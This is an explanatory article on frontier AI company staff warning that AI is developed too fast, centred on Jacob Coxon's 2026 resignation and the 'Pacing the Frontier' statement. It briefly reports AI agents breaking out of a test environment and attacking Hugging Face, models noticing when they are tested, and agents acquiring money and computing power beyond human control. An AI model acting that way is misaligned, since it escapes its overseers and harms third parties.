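# Warnings by AI company staff that frontier AI is being developed too fast

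## Who the insiders are and what they mean by too fast

Since 2020, and in much larger numbers in 2026, current and former staff of frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said that AI is being developed faster than they think wise. These companies, which people in the field also call labs, train the most capable general AI models of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic began with such a dispute, when its founders left OpenAI over safety, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. By September 2026 the chief executives were also saying that development was too fast.

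The companies have nevertheless kept developing more powerful models. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made its systems safe enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with ever more computing power. Two days later OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The Next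 Web described the pattern in its headline *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

Dave Karpf, a critic who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, thinks the contradiction should make people trust Amodei somewhat less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei is asking for a slower race while running the company that is winning it, and that this matters even if his concern is genuine. That is a fair point about who should set the rules, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, or even what they are. "Too fast" covers several complaints about different stages of AI development, and some of them are compatible with continuing it.

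### How a model gets made, and who sets the speed

Work on a new model begins with research, in which staff try changes to the training method, usually in small experiments, and keep what helps. Pretraining follows, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The company then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that rewards the model for passing tests. Staff test the result for skill and dangerous behaviour, often while colleagues are already using it. Finally, the company may release it to customers.

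Executives set the speed of the research stage mostly by deciding who works on what. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved people and resources to improving ChatGPT, delaying work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that its leaders had done the same before when they wanted everyone to focus on one goal, as Bloomberg reported later that month in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times*. These orders concerned a product and not the strength of the next model, but they show that executives have the authority to reassign staff.

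AI systems now do much of the work in this stage. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Humans still chose the goals. OpenAI described a similar division in September, saying that people still set the research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A researcher can usually pick the next experiment, but the publicly known decisions to start or hold back a large training run were announced by leaders on the company's behalf.

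For the later stages, the companies have safety frameworks, which are written policies on which safeguards must be in place before they train or release more capable models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level of danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused some portions of its work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The framework therefore had some effect, but OpenAI wrote it, ran the tests and judged the result, and was rewriting the document that same month.

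Astra came out in early September, but OpenAI had started training the more powerful model on 28 August, before it had finished deciding about the last one. Slower releases therefore need not mean a slower pace, if pace means how fast the capabilities of models advance. That August, Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). Such a model can speed up research on its successors even if no customer ever uses it. Employees can watch this happen, while outsiders mostly see the releases.

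### What the words mean

Most of the worried staff say that alignment is lagging behind. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to hold to human values in new situations. Pachocki (2026) separates these two aims in *An Alien Mind*. A system with goal alignment tries to do the task it is given, while one with value alignment also acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or don't cover the situation, including when it believes that nobody is watching. Without value alignment, a model could be excellent at finishing its task and still break into someone else's computers to do so.

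Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People use the term for both full and partial automation of that research, sometimes inside one company. Favaro and Clark reserved it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and in June they wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used it for the partial version, in which AI speeds up the people building the next model, and said that this had begun across the industry. The two statements don't conflict, but a reader who assumes they use the same definition will overestimate how much changed between June and September.

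Pacing and pausing are also easy to confuse. Pacing is deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Amodei says explicitly that he does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. A pause is a temporary stop, either to training more capable models or to releasing them. The difference matters because a company that stopped only releases could still train stronger models and use them internally. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios in November 2026, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

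### Four claims that reports run together

When an insider says that things are moving too fast, the complaint is usually one of these:

1. This release was rushed.
2. My company should slow down now, even if its rivals do not.
3. All the companies should slow down together, now.
4. The world should have the means to slow down later, if it needs to.

OpenAI had to answer a version of the rushed-release complaint over GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025, ten days after Altman's code red. An executive said that the emergency had helped but had not set the release date. The company had been building the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Dates and test records could settle whether a release was rushed, but they would be very little evidence about AI in general, since a company can rush a harmless model or take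 its time over a dangerous one. Staff also raise the complaint before a model is released. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described employees who doubted that their strongest internal models could ever be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

Explicit calls for one company to slow down alone are harder to find. Pachocki comes close by promising that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves the company to decide when that is needed. Anthropic has gone further. In November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment first. No incident had forced the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum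 LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and "paused" is accurate enough for that one model. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, but a company can accept a delay of that size and still refuse to fall behind.

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wants an immediate joint slowdown. In July 2026 Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the only way to survive was to coordinate. The executives who answered Amodei in September made a milder version of the same demand.

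That July, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It did not ask the government to use those tools yet. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said the staff were urging the government to slow the pace, and Gold and colleagues described the letter in a similar way six weeks later. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) correctly reported that the signers wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

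The signatures show why this distinction matters. Gao's call for a joint slowdown was a personal comment attached to that statement. Amodei also signed it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while asking for a slower pace. They disagree about what to do next, but both could sign because they agree that the option should exist. A long list of names is therefore good evidence that many staff want the option, but weak evidence that they want a slowdown today.

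Someone can likewise accept one of the other claims without accepting the rest. In their June paper for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark expected that the company would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thought that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in front. A rushed release also doesn't show that the whole field should slow down, since it might only show that one company needs a longer testing period.

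### Who is speaking, and what they are placed to know

Safety researchers study how models behave, how to train them to behave better and how to catch them when they don't, so they are the people best placed to judge the state of those methods. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, was describing current methods when he wrote in September 2026 that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". His colleague Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, was making a personal judgement about systems that nobody has built when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. It also seems likely that people who choose safety work were more worried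 than their colleagues to begin with, so their alarm can't be taken as typical of a whole company.

Capability researchers make the models stronger, and they learn how strong the next one is before almost anybody else. They also notice the speed in their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had grasped them but felt "locked in a race to get there first". I would give a warning from this group a little extra weight because it counts against the speaker's own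 line of work.

Unlike either group of researchers, executives know the training plans, the finances, and what rivals and governments have told them in private. They are also the people who could act on a warning, and they have the most money at stake. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", whereas several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both could be right, since an executive may believe that AI could end in catastrophe and still not know the testers' latest findings.

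The remaining staff work on products, policy, security, strategy and other areas. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in September 2026 of AI agents that earn their own money and buy their own computing power beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone in that job is better placed to judge how ready governments are than whether a given training method works. Job titles do not always make clear what kind of work someone does. Gao at OpenAI and Mike Krieger, an Anthropic signer of the July statement, both have the title "member of technical staff", which could mean work on safety, capabilities or products.

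Former employees no longer have a job to lose by speaking out, but their knowledge of the company becomes outdated. Their reasons for leaving can also be unclear. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped his resignation with departures over safety, ethics and companies moving too fast. Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. He may have been objecting to the speed of development, but he could just as easily have meant something else.

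## Resignations and public warnings from 2020 to 2026

Sharma's reasons for leaving were harder to interpret than most. Several of the departures that journalists now list as warnings about speed were mainly about something else. The early departures mostly concerned how one company treated its safety work. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached by far the most people. He complained about the race to develop AI and didn't accuse either of his former employers of specific misconduct.

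### From Anthropic's founders to Steven Adler

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left in December 2020. Several colleagues went with him, and they started Anthropic the next year. They argued that their approach to safety was more responsible, according to Gold and colleagues. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked Amodei and said that the group was planning a project with less product development and more research. The founders made no public accusation when they left and did not publicly ask OpenAI to slow down, so their departure does not directly support any of the four claims. Their company soon trained models that competed with OpenAI's, which shows that a dispute about safety can lead to another company joining the race.

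Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk. His warning was about the field rather than Google, which he wrote on Twitter had acted very responsibly. Google answered that it remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In the same interview, he said that companies should not scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them, which is a version of the third claim, a joint slowdown now. He based his warning on his own judgement of how quickly the models were improving. He has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*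 (2026).

Jan Leike did criticise his own company. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had at the time. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike wanted OpenAI to put safety first whatever its rivals did. That is close to the second claim, that one company should slow down alone, but he never said that training should slow. He joined Anthropic later that month.

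Sutskever resigned amid a dispute about safety, but he gave no warning on the public record. Lichtenberg connects his resignation with disputes that followed Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. Sutskever's farewell message, however, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. He may have thought otherwise, particularly since OpenAI's exit contracts then discouraged criticism, a problem that current and former staff raised in the "right to warn" letter in June 2024.

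Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, partly on tests for dangerous capabilities, announced his departure in January 2025 and wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. He argued that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Even if one developer wanted to be careful, he said, rivals could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up. He hoped that labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. Adler was making the third claim, and he supported it with reasoning rather than inside information. Coxon made much the same argument to a far larger audience 20 months later.

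### Two resignations in one week of February 2026

Sharma had led his safeguards team since its launch the year before, according to The American Bazaar, so he was well placed to describe problems with Anthropic's safety work, but his letter hardly did so. He warned of peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. In a footnote, he explained that some people call this a "poly-crisis" and cited a book whose subtitle, Gizmodo noted, mentions "CosmoErotic Humanism". The American Bazaar thought that Sharma was hinting at a gap between what Anthropic says in public and what it does. His remark about values could be read that way, but people could say the same of almost any workplace. The letter doesn't clearly support any of the four claims.

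Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and gave a clearer reason in an essay for The New York Times, where she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, and that advertising built on that archive could manipulate them in ways that nobody has the tools to understand. According to BBC News, she also feared that OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. Her complaint is specific and easy to check against OpenAI's advertising. But it concerns how a company makes money from its models, so she should not be counted among the people who left over the speed of AI development.

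### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities. He expected such systems to be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources" (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). He then wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

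The later posts were about what to do. Coxon called entering the "endgame" a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", its internal chat program. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon thought such incidents had made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible, but that the US was not on track to prevent a global race. In the sixth post, he wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. In the last post, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

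This is the third claim, and the ban Coxon had in mind was a pause in making models more capable, not just in releasing them. He did not ask Anthropic to stop while OpenAI carried on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

Coxon gave his evidence mostly in interviews, and it was modest. He told Axios that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them and think about it, which makes the tests harder to trust. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also thought that Anthropic's staff could be excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China,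 and that this fear helped justify pressing ahead. He told The Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, and that people inside the labs commonly talked of "crunch time", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

Critics quickly questioned how much Coxon could know. He had said that he spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", but only a small part of that was at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months, which is consistent with his statement that staff must stay six months before they own their shares and that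 he left two months short. Even four months isn't long to study a company's culture, and his job was training models, not aligning them. The replies of people who had worked at Anthropic longer are better evidence about its internal affairs than Coxon's thread.

### What serving colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger replied within 90 minutes to Coxon's post about what the builders believe. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. (Gold and colleagues misreported this as under 10%.) The Next Web reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

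The sentence about the plan is better evidence than the estimate, which got most of the attention. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he was describing the state of his own field, whereas nobody has data for calculating the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The Next Web pointed out that a subjective probability of an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. According to Axios, people inside a lab may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside tend to hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that an aeroplane will crash.

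Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among specialists. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan recalled that the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Those questions set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is more pessimistic. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, not current models.

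Samuel Marks wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. He described the plan for alignment, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that slowing down was the intent of the July statement on pacing. At least one signer therefore wanted more than the statement requested. His post supports the third claim, though he didn't specify how many staff he meant.

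Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. This does not necessarily mean that Benton agreed with all of it. In his thread, Coxon reported what his colleagues believe and also judged that both companies are behaving irresponsibly. Someone who still works at one of them may well accept the report without sharing that judgment.

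Other staff were more specific about what they agreed with. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among peers and that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks of recursively self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought that at the "current frankly terrifying pace" humanity would need a good deal of luck to avoid all the ways that AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these posts and asked why the staff had not spoken up sooner. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote that she also thought the industry needed to slow down, according to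 The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

The replies are very strong evidence that people in several labs privately hold the fear Coxon described. They are much weaker evidence for his charge that neither company is acting responsibly, which Hubinger's "trying its best" comment partly contradicts.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its safety framework and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It also said that the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful and verifiable way to "pace how we release powerful models", according to City AM. Coxon, however, was worried about making models more capable at all, whether or not anyone released them.

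Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argued that the two men agreed only on the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei had just published a plan that ruled out halting training and let Anthropic decide its own pace. paddo saw the dispute as one over who controls the technology, which seems right, but it was premature to say that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing." Two months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, although nothing on the record shows that Coxon's resignation caused the delay, and it was a much smaller step than he had asked for.

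### Sceptics outside the labs

The sharpest disagreement came from outside the companies. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. According to The Next Web, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that the free market and cooperation with government could limit the harm. Michael was hardly neutral, since the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models.

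The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a more technical reason for doubt. He argued that the systems that frighten the staff are a narrow type of agent: an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, and repeats. Such a program becomes dangerous when its builders give it hacking tools, remove the usual restrictions and leave it unsupervised for days. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that these agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects them to do serious harm anyway and wants the companies to stop making them more powerful. He disagrees with the staff about what the agents will become, but his demand would still slow part of their work. The incidents of summer 2026 are compatible with both views.

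### Why 169 million views are not evidence

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon was junior to both of them. Leike complained about priorities at one company and Coxon about a race between companies, so Lichtenberg goes a little too far in calling Leike's post "nearly identical". But this difference can't plausibly explain why Coxon's post got 28 times as many views.

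Timing probably explains some of it. Leike wrote when few people had strong feelings about the AI industry. By September 2026 the industry had become unpopular for more ordinary reasons, and in polls that Lichtenberg cites, at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. The attack on Hugging Face had also given people an example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Coxon also prepared his announcement. He must have spoken to The Wall Street Journal in advance, because it published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread went up. The replies from senior colleagues are the only one of these explanations that bears on whether Coxon was right. paddo thinks they mattered most, because they turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure.

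In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can spread without new evidence, a process they called an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so a vivid claim makes the danger seem more probable to those who hear it. Some of them repeat the claim. Others repeat it because they take the first group's belief as evidence, or because agreeing makes them look good. Each repetition brings the claim to mind for more people, which leads to more repetition.

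Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning just as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience makes him neither more nor less credible than Leike or Sharma. Reach would count as evidence only if true warnings usually spread further than false ones. There is little reason to think they do, since near-identical warnings have reached audiences of very different sizes.

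The replies show a similar pattern on a small scale, because someone who followed the affair through the most widely shared posts would have thought the staff were more certain than some of them are. In the posts that Zeteo collected, Hubinger's "could kill all humans" had 40.2 million views. Wolfe, who declined to estimate the probability of extinction, posted a more careful reply about three hours later that had 506,000. The wording may explain only part of the gap, since Hubinger has the more senior job and was replying directly to Coxon.

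The staff may have been going through a different process. According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called their replies a preference cascade, in which people hide a view for fear of the consequences, then voice it as others speak up and doing so becomes less risky. If staff already feared AI, each reply is a separate piece of evidence about what people in the labs think, whereas their agreement would add almost nothing to Coxon's post if they had come to fear AI because the post was everywhere.

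Staff statements from before 8 September point to the second explanation. More than a thousand staff had signed the July statement, and Pachocki's essay on the need for caution appeared two days before Coxon resigned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that the outlet's journalists had also been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and had found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". The public's alarm looks much more like an availability cascade, because most people who saw the posts had no knowledge of their own to check them against.

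### The missing documents

Journalists' most common complaint about Coxon was that he gave no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that someone could shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

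Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it weakens Coxon's case less than it seems to. The missing documents would be a serious problem if Coxon had accused Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules, but he did not, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety. His complaint was that careful people in a race will eventually have to cut corners. The evidence for or against that is mostly public: what models have done in tests, how good alignment methods are, and how the companies respond to each other. An internal email might make his argument more vivid but not much stronger.

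If he had claimed instead that a company rushed a particular release, the case would rest entirely on dates and test results, and a witness who withheld them would deserve little trust. The vagueness is a problem here too. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is true of the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon's thread is good evidence of what his colleagues say in private, because several of them confirmed it under their own names. But it adds little evidence of the danger itself beyond what Adler had already given in 2025.

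Forlini also wrote that Coxon suggested no legislation. That is fair if she meant a detailed bill, but Coxon did name pacing agreements between labs and a temporary ban on improving capabilities. She did give him credit because resigning without documents might set an easier precedent for colleagues who want to speak without carrying the burden of proof. The replies suggest that she was right, though it will also bring out people who have little to report.

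### Whether the warnings are marketing

A more cynical objection is that frightening warnings help sell the product, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. According to Axios, some people saw Hubinger's post as calculated "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

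If that were the explanation, the warnings should come mostly from people who gain when the company's value rises and who lose little by speaking. The warnings should make the company look good. The people giving them should also sound more frightened in public than in private, since they would have no reason to act scared when no investor is listening.

The marketing explanation fits chief executives fairly well. They own large stakes, they keep their jobs after warning the public, and they often argue that a careful company like theirs should lead AI development. None of that shows that they are insincere, but it means their warnings alone can't rule out the marketing explanation.

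Coxon hardly fits it. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, with the sale approaching, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He also called the company irresponsible. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest in how people see AI. Saying that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes would be an unlikely way to raise the value of those shares, though. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had presumably stayed until their shares vested. Leike moved to a competitor. Of the people in this record who left over safety, Coxon seems to have given up the most relative to what he had.

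Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by posting. But it is hard to see how it helps Anthropic's public offering when the company's head of alignment science says there is no plan for the product it is trying to build. Within days, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for a halt to the offering until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web. When CNN asked Anthropic about the affair, the company pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post saying present AI posed little risk. A company running a fear campaign would be more likely to promote the frightening post than the reassuring one.

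Drake Thomas, also on Anthropic's technical staff, answered the charge by saying he would "burn" his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. He insisted that the staff were simply scared. Thomas seems sincere, but such a promise is untested until somebody asks for the money. Zeteo questioned whether he and his colleagues would follow through once the shares were worth billions.

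The difference between what people say in public and in private is probably the best test of whether the warnings are marketing, and it counts against that explanation. Coxon reported that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Over months of interviews, Axios found the same growing worry among people who had little to gain from talking. Even Newport, who thinks the extinction scenario is wrong and the rhetoric "deranged", believes the staff are sincere. He attributes their behaviour to an ideological belief that they are ushering in a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it.

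A weaker form of the objection still holds, because a company can profit from a fear that its staff really feel. OpenAI's growing problems with trust in May 2024 may have helped Anthropic attract researchers, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in Fortune that month, when Leike himself moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. A reputation for taking danger seriously can therefore help greatly with recruitment alone. There was also another reason for official warnings to multiply just then. As Nolan pointed out, both companies must describe their risks to investors before selling shares, and those may have to include existential risks. It is therefore sensible to give less weight to what a company says in its own name and more to what its staff say against its wishes. Those staff may still be wrong, and Newport would say that they are sincere but mistaken.

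### Rules that would favour the big companies

Some critics think the warnings are aimed at lawmakers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win laws that would benefit itself and burden smaller startups with paperwork, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about his fears of AI. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

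This explanation predicts different speakers than the marketing explanation does. Warnings would come from executives and policy staff at the leading companies, who would ask for rules that a large company can easily afford and a small one cannot. Researchers who leave the industry would not join them, because they no longer share in the profits that such rules would protect. The leading companies would also tend to want the same laws.

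Senate Bill 53, the California law that Sacks had in mind, is a poor example. Its safety reporting requirements fall mainly on large AI companies. Anthropic was also the only major lab to endorse it. If the law mainly protected big companies from small ones, the other big companies should have liked it too.

Whether Coxon's proposed temporary ban on improving model capabilities would favour the leading AI companies depends on details he did not give. It would hit OpenAI and Anthropic first, whereas rules shaped by regulatory capture usually protect incumbents. Yet a ban that covered every developer would also keep the leaders ahead for as long as it lasted, while one that applied only to the strongest models would let smaller companies catch up. Coxon had no shares in Anthropic to protect, and Sacks called him a "whistleblower" whose claims deserved investigation, 11 months after dismissing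 Anthropic's fears as a lobbying tactic.

The suspicion of capture is stronger against Anthropic's official request for an industry-wide way to pace the release of powerful models. Competition authorities would normally question an agreement among a few leading companies on how quickly to release new products, which is presumably why the spokesperson said "lawful". Such an agreement could reduce a real danger and still protect the companies that wrote it. Like the critics who suspect capture, Coxon thought that private companies should not make these decisions alone.

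## How many staff share the concern

Only a few of Jacob Coxon's colleagues backed him by name, and many of them work on safety, so their replies can't show how common his view is. The closest thing to a head count is the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. More than 1,300 people have signed it, but the number of staff who want AI to slow down could be much smaller or much larger. Many signers don't want a slowdown yet, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed with the statement but didn't sign.

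### What the statement asks for

The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They therefore see "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve security and oversight. That option doesn't exist yet, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

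The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they ask nothing of their employers. They also don't specify what the tools would be, who would decide to use them, or how dangerous AI would have to become first. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace, or the only one.

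Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. The signers open by writing that AI could help create a much better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about the chance of a bridge collapsing, someone would close it immediately. He also thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's security breaches, when some signers meant the end of humanity. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

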